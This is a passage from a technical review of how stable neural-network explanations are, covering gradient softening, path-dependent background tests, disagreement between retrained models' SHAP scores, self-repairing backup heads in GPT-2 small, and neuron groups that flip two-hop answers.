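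Measured robustness also depends on the attack. On the ADHD data, the ordinary model kept 81% of its top features when the attack maximised the overall distance between maps, but only 46% when it targeted the ranking. A model can therefore look robust because the attack was weak. R2ET works by training a different model, so it can't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### When two units respond almost equally

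Some common components of image networks either pass a value on unchanged or block it. A *max-pooling* unit takes several responses and passes on only the largest. A *ReLU* passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. When a gradient method works backwards through a max-pooling unit, it sends the whole signal to the largest response and nothing to the others.

Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two responses to a photograph of a bird, 1.00 from the beak and 0.98 from the wing. The gradient map shows only the beak. If a slight change to the photograph raises the wing's response to 1.01, the map shows only the wing, although the unit's output has risen by just 0.01.

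*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) proposes dividing the signal among the responses instead. Each response is weighted by its probability of being the largest if the input varied slightly at random. If each response has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the beak gets a weight of 61% and the wing 39%, and the map shows both. After the change, the wing has a weight of 56% and the beak 44%, so the map shifts a little rather than switching from the beak to the wing. A response of 0.80 would get a weight of only about 0.2% against the beak's 1.00. For a ReLU, the weight is the probability that its input is positive. This softening applies only in the backward pass that produces the explanation, so the model's predictions stay the same. In practice, Satkiewicz and colleagues set the amount of softening with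 fixed parameters and do not measure the noise around each image.

They tested their approach on 1,000 photographs and three networks, using it in place of ordinary gradients in four explanation methods and scoring the results on five measures. It did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive. The two convolutional networks provide the fairest test of softening because it was the only change to their backward pass, and 33 of their 40 comparisons improved. In the third network, a transformer, they changed the backward calculation in another way and left the attention unsoftened.

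On ResNet50, one of the convolutional networks, softening reduced a measure of how far the map moves under small changes to the image from 0.95 to 0.12. Some of that improvement follows from the method itself, since the softened map approximates an average over nearby images. The drop in infidelity from 83 to 6 was less predictable. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of altering the image. Softening helped less consistently with methods that already average over many noisy copies, and it lowered their average on one correlation-based test of faithfulness for both convolutional networks.

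### Whether the explanation should have changed

One objection is that an explanation should change when the model's local behaviour does. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves say that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. On this view, a method that gave both images the same map would fail to show that the network's sensitivity differs between them.

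The objection is right about what a gradient measures, but users often want to know something else. Take a model with two features, a and b, and the output

2a + b + 0.01 sin(1000b)

The slope for a is always 2. The slope for b is 1 + 10 cos(1000b), which ranges from −9 to 11. Changing b by less than 0.002 can take its slope from 11 to 1, moving it from first place to second. Both rankings describe the slopes correctly, but the ripple changes the output by at most 0.01. If a and b both start at 1, setting a to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting b to zero lowers it by about 1, so a matters more for someone asking which feature produced the output. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives these same amounts, whatever the slope for b is at the starting point.

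A change in the gradient map is therefore harder to dismiss if larger interventions, such as masking, show the same change. If masking the beak used to lower the score most and masking the wing now does, the model has changed what it relies on, and a good explanation should show that. If masking has the same effects as before, the gradient map is probably picking up small local fluctuations in the score. Smoothed maps and integrated gradients are better suited to questions about larger changes, but they describe the slope at the exact input less accurately.

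### Two paths between the same images

Larger interventions can cause instability of their own, because the measured response can depend on how the analyst introduces the change. Lei You (2026) studied this in *DECAF* with pairs of images of the same object on different backgrounds. Both images start as the same blur and gradually become clear. At each stage, the response is the difference between the model's scores for the two images.

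The *ordinary magnitude* is the average size of this response, ignoring its sign. DECAF divides it into parts. The response at each stage counts as *evidence* if it has the same sign as the final difference between the two clear images, and as *contradiction* if it has the opposite sign. If the final difference is negligible, the whole response counts as *fragility*. For example, if the responses at three stages are 0.05, −0.10 and 0.30, the average evidence is about 0.117 and the average contradiction about 0.033, which add up to the ordinary magnitude of 0.15. If the last response had been 0.01, below the study's threshold of 0.02, all of the magnitude would have been fragility.

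The study covered 72 image classifiers and revealed the same pairs along two paths, one that sharpened the whole image at once and one that showed it patch by patch. Compared with the first path, the patch path raised both the ordinary magnitude and contradiction about 1.8-fold and more than quadrupled fragility, while evidence barely changed.

The path also affected which models appeared most sensitive to backgrounds. The table shows the rank correlation between the two paths' orderings of the models for two kinds of background swap.

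| Measure | Swap to a random class's background | Swap to a fixed other class's background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary magnitude | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Evidence | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Contradiction | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |
| Fragility | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An auditor who ranked models by ordinary magnitude could therefore reach almost unrelated conclusions from the same images. However, these rankings compare models, so they do not show that a ranking of features within one image would be equally unstable.

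Evidence is stable partly by definition, because both paths use the same final difference to decide which responses count. The final difference itself does not depend on the path, so ranking models by its size would give a correlation of 1. It was also slightly better than evidence at identifying cases where a new background substantially changed the prediction. The intermediate stages were more useful for ranking features when the test altered the features differently from the explanation. On synthetic pictures of birds, evidence from nine stages had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with the measured importance of the parts, compared with 0.32 for the final difference alone. When the test used the same alteration as the explanation, the extra stages added only 0.007 to the correlation.

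### Explanations from retrained models

Retraining a model can change the ranking even when the input stays the same. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained 200 versions of a French language model to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. They kept the 100 most accurate versions, among which the best and worst did not differ significantly in accuracy, and generated explanations only for texts that all 100 put in the same class.

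For one short article, Bogaert and colleagues listed the seven words that mattered most to each model. When training had adjusted only the final classification layer, the 100 lists drew on just ten different words. When training had adjusted the whole network, most of the words in the article appeared on at least one list. The researchers summarised the variation by correlating each explanation with the average of the others. This works well if the explanations scatter around one typical pattern, but if they form two distinct groups, the average may resemble neither.

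In an early version of *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) developed EvoXplain, a method to check for such groups. EvoXplain retrains a model hundreds of times and computes SHAP scores for test cases near the decision boundary. It averages the scores for each model and rescales them so that only their pattern matters. It then uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the models into two or more clusters.

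K-means will divide any set of points into clusters, so EvoXplain uses the *silhouette score* to tell real clusters from noise. A model's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other models in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the models in the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 mean no separation. EvoXplain reports more than one cluster only if the average silhouette passes a threshold and every cluster contains several models.

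EvoXplain found two clusters of explanations among neural networks trained on the Adult census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. Both clusters appeared in each of five divisions of the data into training and test sets. Each division had 200 retrained networks, whose accuracy averaged about 85.3% and barely varied. The smaller cluster held roughly 34% to 41% of the networks. Capital gains had a strong negative score in one cluster and a weak one in the other. The same method found a single cluster for networks that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant, so retraining does not always split the explanations.

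The silhouette scores on the Adult data, which ranged from 0.41 to 0.57, cannot distinguish two separate clusters from one continuous spread. Points spread evenly along a line, with no gap, score about 0.63 when k-means cuts the line in half. EvoXplain also reported two clusters for logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on the tumour data, but the explanations formed a continuous path as Bensmail varied the strength of *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. The later version of the paper says that such populations are not always separate clusters and avoids claims about separation that the data do not support.

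*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement between models. Exact SHAP scores depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the data, so two models that give the same output for every input have the same scores, even if they compute those outputs differently. The paper argues that as equally accurate tree models are trained on more data, their outputs converge, and so do their scores.

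The differences on the Adult data are consistent with this argument, because models trained on limited data can be equally accurate and still make mistakes about different people. But unless the difference is sampling noise, models with different SHAP scores must give different outputs somewhere, perhaps only for the artificial combinations of features that SHAP uses, so they are not computing exactly the same function through different internal mechanisms.

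Researchers often deal with disagreement between explanations by averaging them, which can produce a ranking that matches none of the models. In the later version of the paper, Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic-regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The most and least strongly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highly. One gene, HMGCS2, was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, but in none for weakly regularised models.

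Bensmail then simulated researchers who average the explanations over a range of regularisation strengths and report the top 50 genes. A typical list shared 41 genes with the closest single model, but where the researcher had centred the range mostly determined which model was closest. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range. In a reconstruction of a published study, refitted on 20 resamples of its patients, the closest refit shared only 23 of the averaged list's 50 genes, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 refits.

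## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Removing the parts of a language model that produce a behaviour can leave the behaviour almost intact. On indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small relies mainly on three *name-mover heads*, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an average answer margin of 2.57 logits on their test sentences, to which the three name movers directly add 2.52. When they set these heads' outputs to zero, the margin fell by only 0.28. Ablation alone would therefore suggest that the name movers account for about a ninth of the behaviour.

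Other heads make up the difference, including eight *backup heads*, which can also copy the correct name but contribute little while the name movers are working. The table shows how far the margin falls when each group is removed.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when each head is removed alone | Drop when all are removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
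| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Either group can largely compensate for the loss of the other, so neither looks important when removed alone.

When the name movers were removed, the eight backup heads' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, a gain of 1.11. The model's other 133 heads went from lowering the margin by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39, a gain of 1.16. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the known backup group.

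### Earlier evidence of self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022, when they knocked out the name movers and found that other heads took over the copying. They also found two *negative name movers*, which attend to the correct name but lower its score. They speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the training penalty for confident mistakes.

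A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reported similar behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. Often a later attention layer contributed more to the answer as a result. Some late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

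*Self-repair* is the general name for this compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as the difference between what a head directly adds to the correct token's logit and how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

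Rushing and Nanda traced perhaps 30% of the repair to LayerNorm, a step that divides the running sum by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so LayerNorm scales up the rest. This raises the correct token's logit even if no other head or neuron responds. They also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less once the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

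### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, searches for the backups of a given set of heads. The analyst supplies the set, here the three name movers, and treats the other 141 heads as candidates. The method has four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all possible next tokens.
2. Remove each candidate by itself and record how the logits change.
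3. Remove the name movers together and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. With the name movers still removed, remove each candidate as well and record how the logits change from the new baseline.

Each candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

growth = (size of the change in step 4) − (size of the change in step 2)

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. Variance ignores a shift shared by every token, which is appropriate because such a shift does not affect the probabilities. If a head's effect has size 0.01 with the name movers present and 0.09 without them, its growth is 0.08. A head whose effect is 0.50 both times has zero growth, however important it is. The method can be used without knowing which name is correct.

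The growth in a candidate's effect on the logits also captures backups that appear only when several heads are removed together. Gong and colleagues prove that this change equals the sum of all the candidate's interactions with the removed heads, singly, in pairs and as a trio. The method measures this total directly, so it does not need to test every combination.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

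The name movers are removed because studying each candidate head in the intact model may not show which ones are backups. According to a proposition by Gong and colleagues, a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, even though only the backup matters once the primary head is gone.

Their proof uses what amounts to an OR gate, which gives an output if either of its two inputs is on. Let p be the primary head and b the backup, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed. The answer margin is

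M = p + (1 − p)b

A third head, n, is also active but has no influence on M.

| Removed | Margin M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| n | 1 |
| p | 1 |
| p and b | 0 |
| p and n | 1 |

When p is present, removing either b or n changes nothing. The gradient of M with respect to b is 1 − p, which is zero, and the gradient with respect to n is also zero. Any score built from these quantities must therefore rank b and n equally. Once p is removed, b has an effect of 1, while n still has none.

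The proposition covers only scores that consider each head in isolation. Comparing heads with one another in the intact model could still reveal the backups, and on GPT-2 small this works well.

### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well various methods rank the eight known backups above the other candidate heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

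| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect size with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The third method uses step 4 without subtracting step 2. It does worse than growth because it also gives high ranks to heads that were already important.

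Despite its high AUC, the growth ranking had only four of the eight backups in its top eight and about six in its top twenty. Dividing the two effect sizes instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top twenty, with an AUC of 0.984, but the difference in AUC was not statistically significant.

Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, almost as high as the AUC for growth. These particular backups can therefore be found without removing the name movers.

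The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but normally contribute little. Three of the five were known backups. Growth distinguished the heads on this list from the others with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing one head at a time.

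The backups grow in response to losing the name movers in particular, rather than any three heads. The control removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because they best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the logits. With these sets, the average AUC on new prompts was about 0.40, which is below chance. LayerNorm does not explain this growth either, since holding the normalisation at its original scale raised the AUC to 0.983.

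### Whether the recovered heads carry the repair

A head's effect can grow even if the head does little to preserve the answer. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing the eight known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

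These results show that the selected heads take part in the repair, but a larger loss does not mean that a method identified the backups more accurately. Freezing the eight heads picked by the best gradient-based method caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a known backup.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the new heads fill a gap in the original explanation. If a circuit is complete, removing heads should affect it as it affects the full model. They removed the name movers from the full model and from the original circuit, which lacks the backups, and measured how much the margin fell in each. The difference between the two drops is the circuit's *incompleteness*. It was 0.47 for the original circuit and 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads. Adding random heads instead gave 0.50. Wang and colleagues' full circuit, which includes the known backups,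 had an incompleteness of 0.30.

A circuit can score well on incompleteness by matching the size of the model's reaction with the wrong heads. The heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. So the researchers also compared the damage from removing each selected set, along with the name movers, to the damage from removing the known backups. For the growth ranking, the margins differed by 0.99 logits on average. Gong and colleagues call this a close match, but it is large relative to a full margin of 2.57, and the average difference for random heads was 1.24.

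The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight of them, with up to 8 billion parameters, on copying repeated sequences. No one has documented the backup heads in these models, so the researchers removed the four main copying heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. Across the eight models, the ten chosen by growth did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ten random heads. But growth's large advantage on GPT-2 small did not appear in this test, where a gradient-based method that used only the intact model did about as well, averaging 6.9 times the random damage against 6.7 for growth.

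### An account in which nothing switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating units are already coupled to the main signal in the intact model and counteract it, and that removing the signal releases them in proportion to the amount removed. This differs from the idea of a dormant backup, which suggests that a head is off until the primary heads fail.

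To test this, they needed to vary the signal gradually. They gave four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the *core*, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They described every intervention on a core neuron by its *dose*, λ. If the neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then setting the activation to v gives a dose of

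λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

The normal value has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the partner's value has a dose of −1.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, well past the value for the opposite answer. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation gives doses centred on 0 if the reference data are balanced, but a dose can be far from 0 when a pair's two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues observed doses as large as 5.1. Some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair may therefore have come from giving each prompt a different dose.

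The researchers then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had received the same dose, and recorded how far the answer margin fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. They propose that, for doses between −1 and 1, a unit's contribution follows a straight line, which they call the *affine law*:

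E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal about the answer, and γ (gamma) is the strength of the unit's coupling to the core. A unit with negative γ is a *counterweight*, and one with positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted values on true statements are −0.33 for *own* and −0.73 for γ. Its contribution is therefore −1.06 logits normally, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. Under the linear fit, the neuron responds in the same way to every change in the core, including small ones within the normal range. An analyst who compared only the normal contribution with the one at a dose of −1 would see a harmful neuron become helpful and might conclude instead that it had switched on.

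### How well the law fits

Of the 81 units the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for the models' units in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie".

The slope is reliable, but the response may not follow a straight line. The researchers fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the response at two others. These predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but a slightly curved line predicted the same points considerably better. The researchers acknowledge that this test shows only that the response is smooth. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off.

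The weights offer some independent evidence that the coupling exists before anyone intervenes. In all four models, the units whose input weights aligned best with the core's output tended to have the steepest slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, the alignment correlated with each unit's normal contribution about as well as it did with the slope.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition on a larger scale. In five of the seven model families they studied, many layers partly cancelled the previous layer's output while the model was running normally. When they strengthened a layer's output, the next layer's opposition increased almost linearly. The five families include close relatives of all four models Ahmad and colleagues tested. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the finding does not directly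 support their account of its backup heads.

Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small separately, on pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. The core consisted of two of the three name movers, both in layer 9. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where they can respond to the core. Seven of them followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and the researchers classed five of them as backups.

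Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), one of the two negative name movers, compensated most strongly, with a slope of −0.89. The next steepest slope was −0.13. Earlier research found that this head lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so it suppresses less. This may explain much of the compensation from outside the eight known backups.

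Of the other three heads, two had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response. The third, head 11.10, which is the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7, and when the researchers controlled both together, its response became almost straight.

### What would decide between the accounts

A full ablation cannot distinguish a switch from a counterweight, because it compares only two points, the primary head intact and the primary head removed. Even the OR gate, which hides b from every test of single heads, is ambiguous. If p can take values between 0 and 1, the formula gives b an effect of 1 − p, which grows linearly as p falls. Weakening the primary head from 1 to 0.9 then gives the backup an effect of 0.1. A true switch would leave b's effect at zero until p fell below some threshold.

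Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps and measured how much the margin fell when they then removed a backup head. Their own data support a gradual response.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average drop from removing a backup head |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The drop grows by about 0.014 at every step, with no sign of a threshold. However, each figure is an average over eight heads and many sentences, so the results could look like a straight line even if different heads switched on at different points.

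The drop is also positive at the start, so on average these heads already help the intact model produce the correct name. They are counterweights only in the sense that they help less when the name movers are strong. For such heads, "released from opposition" and "gradually recruited" may describe the same behaviour.

The two methods pick out different units. Suppose a head's contribution goes from −1.0 to −0.3 when the name movers are removed. The head has repaired 0.7 logits of the margin, but the size of its effect has shrunk, so conditional co-ablation will tend to rank it low. This matters for head 10.7, which Gong and colleagues repeatedly selected when they instead picked heads by the change in their direct contribution. Freezing the heads selected this way caused a loss of 1.62 logits, compared with 0.90 for the growth ranking. If counterweights do most of the repair, a list of heads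 whose effects grow will leave out some of the most important ones.

Head 10.6 is the best candidate for a genuine switch. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 logits when they removed the name movers. It is also one of two heads for which Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable slope. They say a unit would be a genuine switch if it had almost no coupling in the normal range but became active under ablation, and that their results do not rule this out.

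The two measurements of head 10.6 are not directly comparable. Gong and colleagues set the name movers to zero, which can be an extreme intervention, and measured only the head's direct contribution, which LayerNorm can inflate. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged activations between paired sentences and measured the head's total effect, including the reactions of later layers. Their result also depends on the choice of reference, because all ten heads had reliable slopes under the convention they used for the true-or-false task.

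An experiment could decide between the counterweight account and a switch by weakening the name movers in small steps on the same sentences, holding LayerNorm fixed, and recording head 10.6's contribution on each sentence separately. A contribution that rose from the first step would support the counterweight account, while one that stayed flat and then rose suddenly would show a switch.

How backup heads respond to changes in the name movers affects how an analyst can find a rival route before it takes over. If the backups respond in proportion to the change, small changes will reveal them if the measurements are precise enough. If some backups switch on only after a large enough change, small changes will miss them, and the route margin in the intact model won't show that another route is available.

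## The neurons that change an answer from Scar to Simba

GPT-2 small gave almost the same answers without its three name-mover heads. When removing components does change an answer, those components can seem to be the explanation. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, has the working hypothesis that most neurons in modern language models have one understandable main function. In an example from the essay, Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. Without a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, it answers "Simba", the hero.

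The 18 neurons came from an attribution graph, a diagram that traces which components contributed to an output. Removing them lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91, so the drop depended on which neurons were removed.

The experiment doesn't show whether four of the neurons would have been enough, whether a different group would have had the same effect, or whether this group affects answers to other questions. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, points out that the public essay also doesn't report how Goodfire chose the number 18 or what it put in place of the neurons' normal activations. Yavuz, an engineer at a Turkish software company, does not dispute the demonstration, but studied the same issues in smaller models. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and tested all 2¹² = 4,096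 subsets of them.

### Choosing the twelve neurons

Yavuz wrote 20 *two-hop* questions, which require a model to work out one fact before it can find another. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must go from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Simba is the *bridge*, and the whole sequence is a *chain*. Another chain goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris.

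Yavuz tested three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They answered nearly all the single steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 full questions. Yavuz kept a chain for a model only if the model got both steps and the full question right, with an answer margin of at least 1 logit. That left 11 chains each for Qwen and Llama, and 10 for Gemma.

The answer margin here is the logit of the correct answer's first token minus the logit of the bridge's first token. Let m₀ be the margin before any intervention and m(S) the margin after an intervention on the subset S. The effect of the intervention is

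Δ(S) = m₀ − m(S)

The answer *flips* when Δ(S) is greater than m₀, because the model then scores the bridge above the correct answer.

The main intervention was patching. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the chosen neurons' activations into a run on the full question. Yavuz patched only the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model starts its answer.

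To choose the neurons, Yavuz first estimated each one's effect by multiplying the difference between its two activations by the gradient of the margin. Yavuz then patched each of the 300 neurons with the largest estimates individually. The final group consisted of the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Adding the second six made it possible to include neurons that are weak alone. Even so, this method would probably have missed a neuron that behaved like the dormant backup in the OR gate, with no gradient and no effect of its own.

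A *minimal flipping subset* flips the answer but contains no smaller subset that does. Two minimal flipping subsets are *disjoint alternatives* if they share no neurons.

### How few neurons are enough

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching all 12 neurons flips the answer | 10 of 11 chains | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The model's written answer begins with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
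| Patching 12 random neurons flips the answer | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, chain by chain | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint alternatives | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

None of the 28 flips needed all 12 neurons, and eight needed only one. For the Lion King question, the smallest flipping subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect on that question grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons.

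In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, either of two subsets with no neuron in common could flip the answer. This evidence comes only from the logits, because Yavuz did not have the models write out answers under the disjoint alternatives. Yavuz did have Qwen write out its answer to the Lion King question for four different four-neuron subsets. Qwen answered "Simba" each time, but all four subsets contained the same two neurons.

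Disrupting either of the two disjoint subsets of neurons is enough to put "Simba" ahead of "Scar", so the model needs both subsets to keep their normal activations to answer "Scar". The subsets therefore don't show that the model had two independent ways of reaching "Scar". If it had, disrupting one would have left the other to produce the answer, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. An analyst who found only one subset could correctly report that disrupting it changes the answer, but would be wrong to conclude that the answer depends on those neurons alone.

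### Alternatives are rarer when the answer margin is large

Disjoint alternatives were much more common when the model had been close to giving the other answer. Among the flipped chains, 13 of the 15 with an answer margin below 4 logits had them, compared with 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. In the other nine, every pair of flipping subsets shared at least one neuron. Patching did not flip the answer in four further chains, all with margins of at least 4.6 logits.

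Part of this link is arithmetic. If the effects of patching individual neurons are positive and add up, disjoint alternatives can exist only if the whole group lowers the margin by more than twice its starting value. Suppose that patching four neurons lowers the margin by 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 logits, for a total of 5.5. If the margin starts at 2.2, the first and fourth neurons together flip the answer (2.8), and so do the second and third (2.7). If the margin starts at 3.0, neither pair is enough. The minimal flipping subsets are then the first and second neurons, the first and third, and the last three together, and any two of these subsets share a neuron.

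The real effects were not quite additive. On the seven chains that qualified for all three models, the full group in Gemma lowered the margin by a median of 1.80 times its starting value. Five of the seven had disjoint alternatives, meaning that two separate parts of the group each had an effect above 1. At least two of those five must therefore have had a full effect of 1.80 or less, although the effects of the two parts add up to more than 2. Yavuz's fitted lines also show effects levelling off, with subsets typically achieving about 80% of the sum of their neurons' individual effects. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing both the name movers and the backup heads did more damage than the separate removals combined.

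The size of the link between the margin and the number of alternatives is uncertain. Yavuz calls the analysis exploratory and chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen. The chains and margins are also confounded, because chains with small margins may differ in other ways that affect the number of alternatives. The 32 combinations of model and chain draw on only 15 questions, so they are not independent observations. On the seven shared chains, Qwen had both the largest margins and the fewest alternatives, so a difference between models could look like an effect of the margin. One way to remove the arithmetic part of the link would be to compare confident and uncertain answers again, counting subsets that achieve a fixed fraction of the full group's effect, whatever the starting margin.

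Whether a group looks unique also depends on the analyst's threshold. When Yavuz stopped counting exact ties as flips, the number of Qwen chains with disjoint alternatives fell from four to three. *ApproxBrain* (2026) found a similar dependence in a simulation based on a wiring diagram of real neurons. With an error tolerance of 0.05, only one of the minimal circuits it found could perform the task, but with a tolerance of 0.10 at least three could.

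A small answer margin, meaning the model nearly gave the other answer, is still a useful warning that many small groups of neurons may be able to change the answer, and that the group an analyst reports may be just the first one found. A large margin is weaker evidence that the reported group is the only one, because Yavuz searched for alternatives only among the 12 selected neurons. The link may also not hold for other kinds of explanation, since the SHAP explanations that Hwang and colleagues studied were sometimes less stable for confident predictions.

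### A group that passed the usual tests

Before the work on two-hop questions, Yavuz ran a study showing that a group of neurons can pass a random control without carrying any visible information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons based on the effect of setting them to zero, then replaced their activations in several ways. The answer margin in this study was the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other letter.

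| Intervention | Median drop in the answer margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 selected neurons to zero | 27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |
| Give the selected neurons their values from another capital question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Give them their values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |
| Give them their average values on other capital questions | 0% |

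By most standards the group looked like a good explanation. Zeroing it had a large effect, while zeroing random neurons had none. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and subsets of the group ranked in nearly the same order by effect when the questions were rephrased. Zeroing a group chosen on the first ten questions also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. The same neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect for every question, even after Yavuz swapped the two options.

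Yet replacing the neurons' values with their values from other questions worked just as well as keeping the originals. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions, so setting a neuron to zero moved it about twenty times as far as it normally varied. The model needs this nearly constant signal to answer well, but nothing in the results suggests that the signal carries information about Paris. Someone who ran only the usual tests could easily have concluded that these neurons store the capital of France.

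The explanation's transfer to new questions should have raised suspicion here, although transfer normally counts in an explanation's favour. If the group of neurons carried the fact about Paris, there would be no obvious reason for it to matter equally for every other capital.

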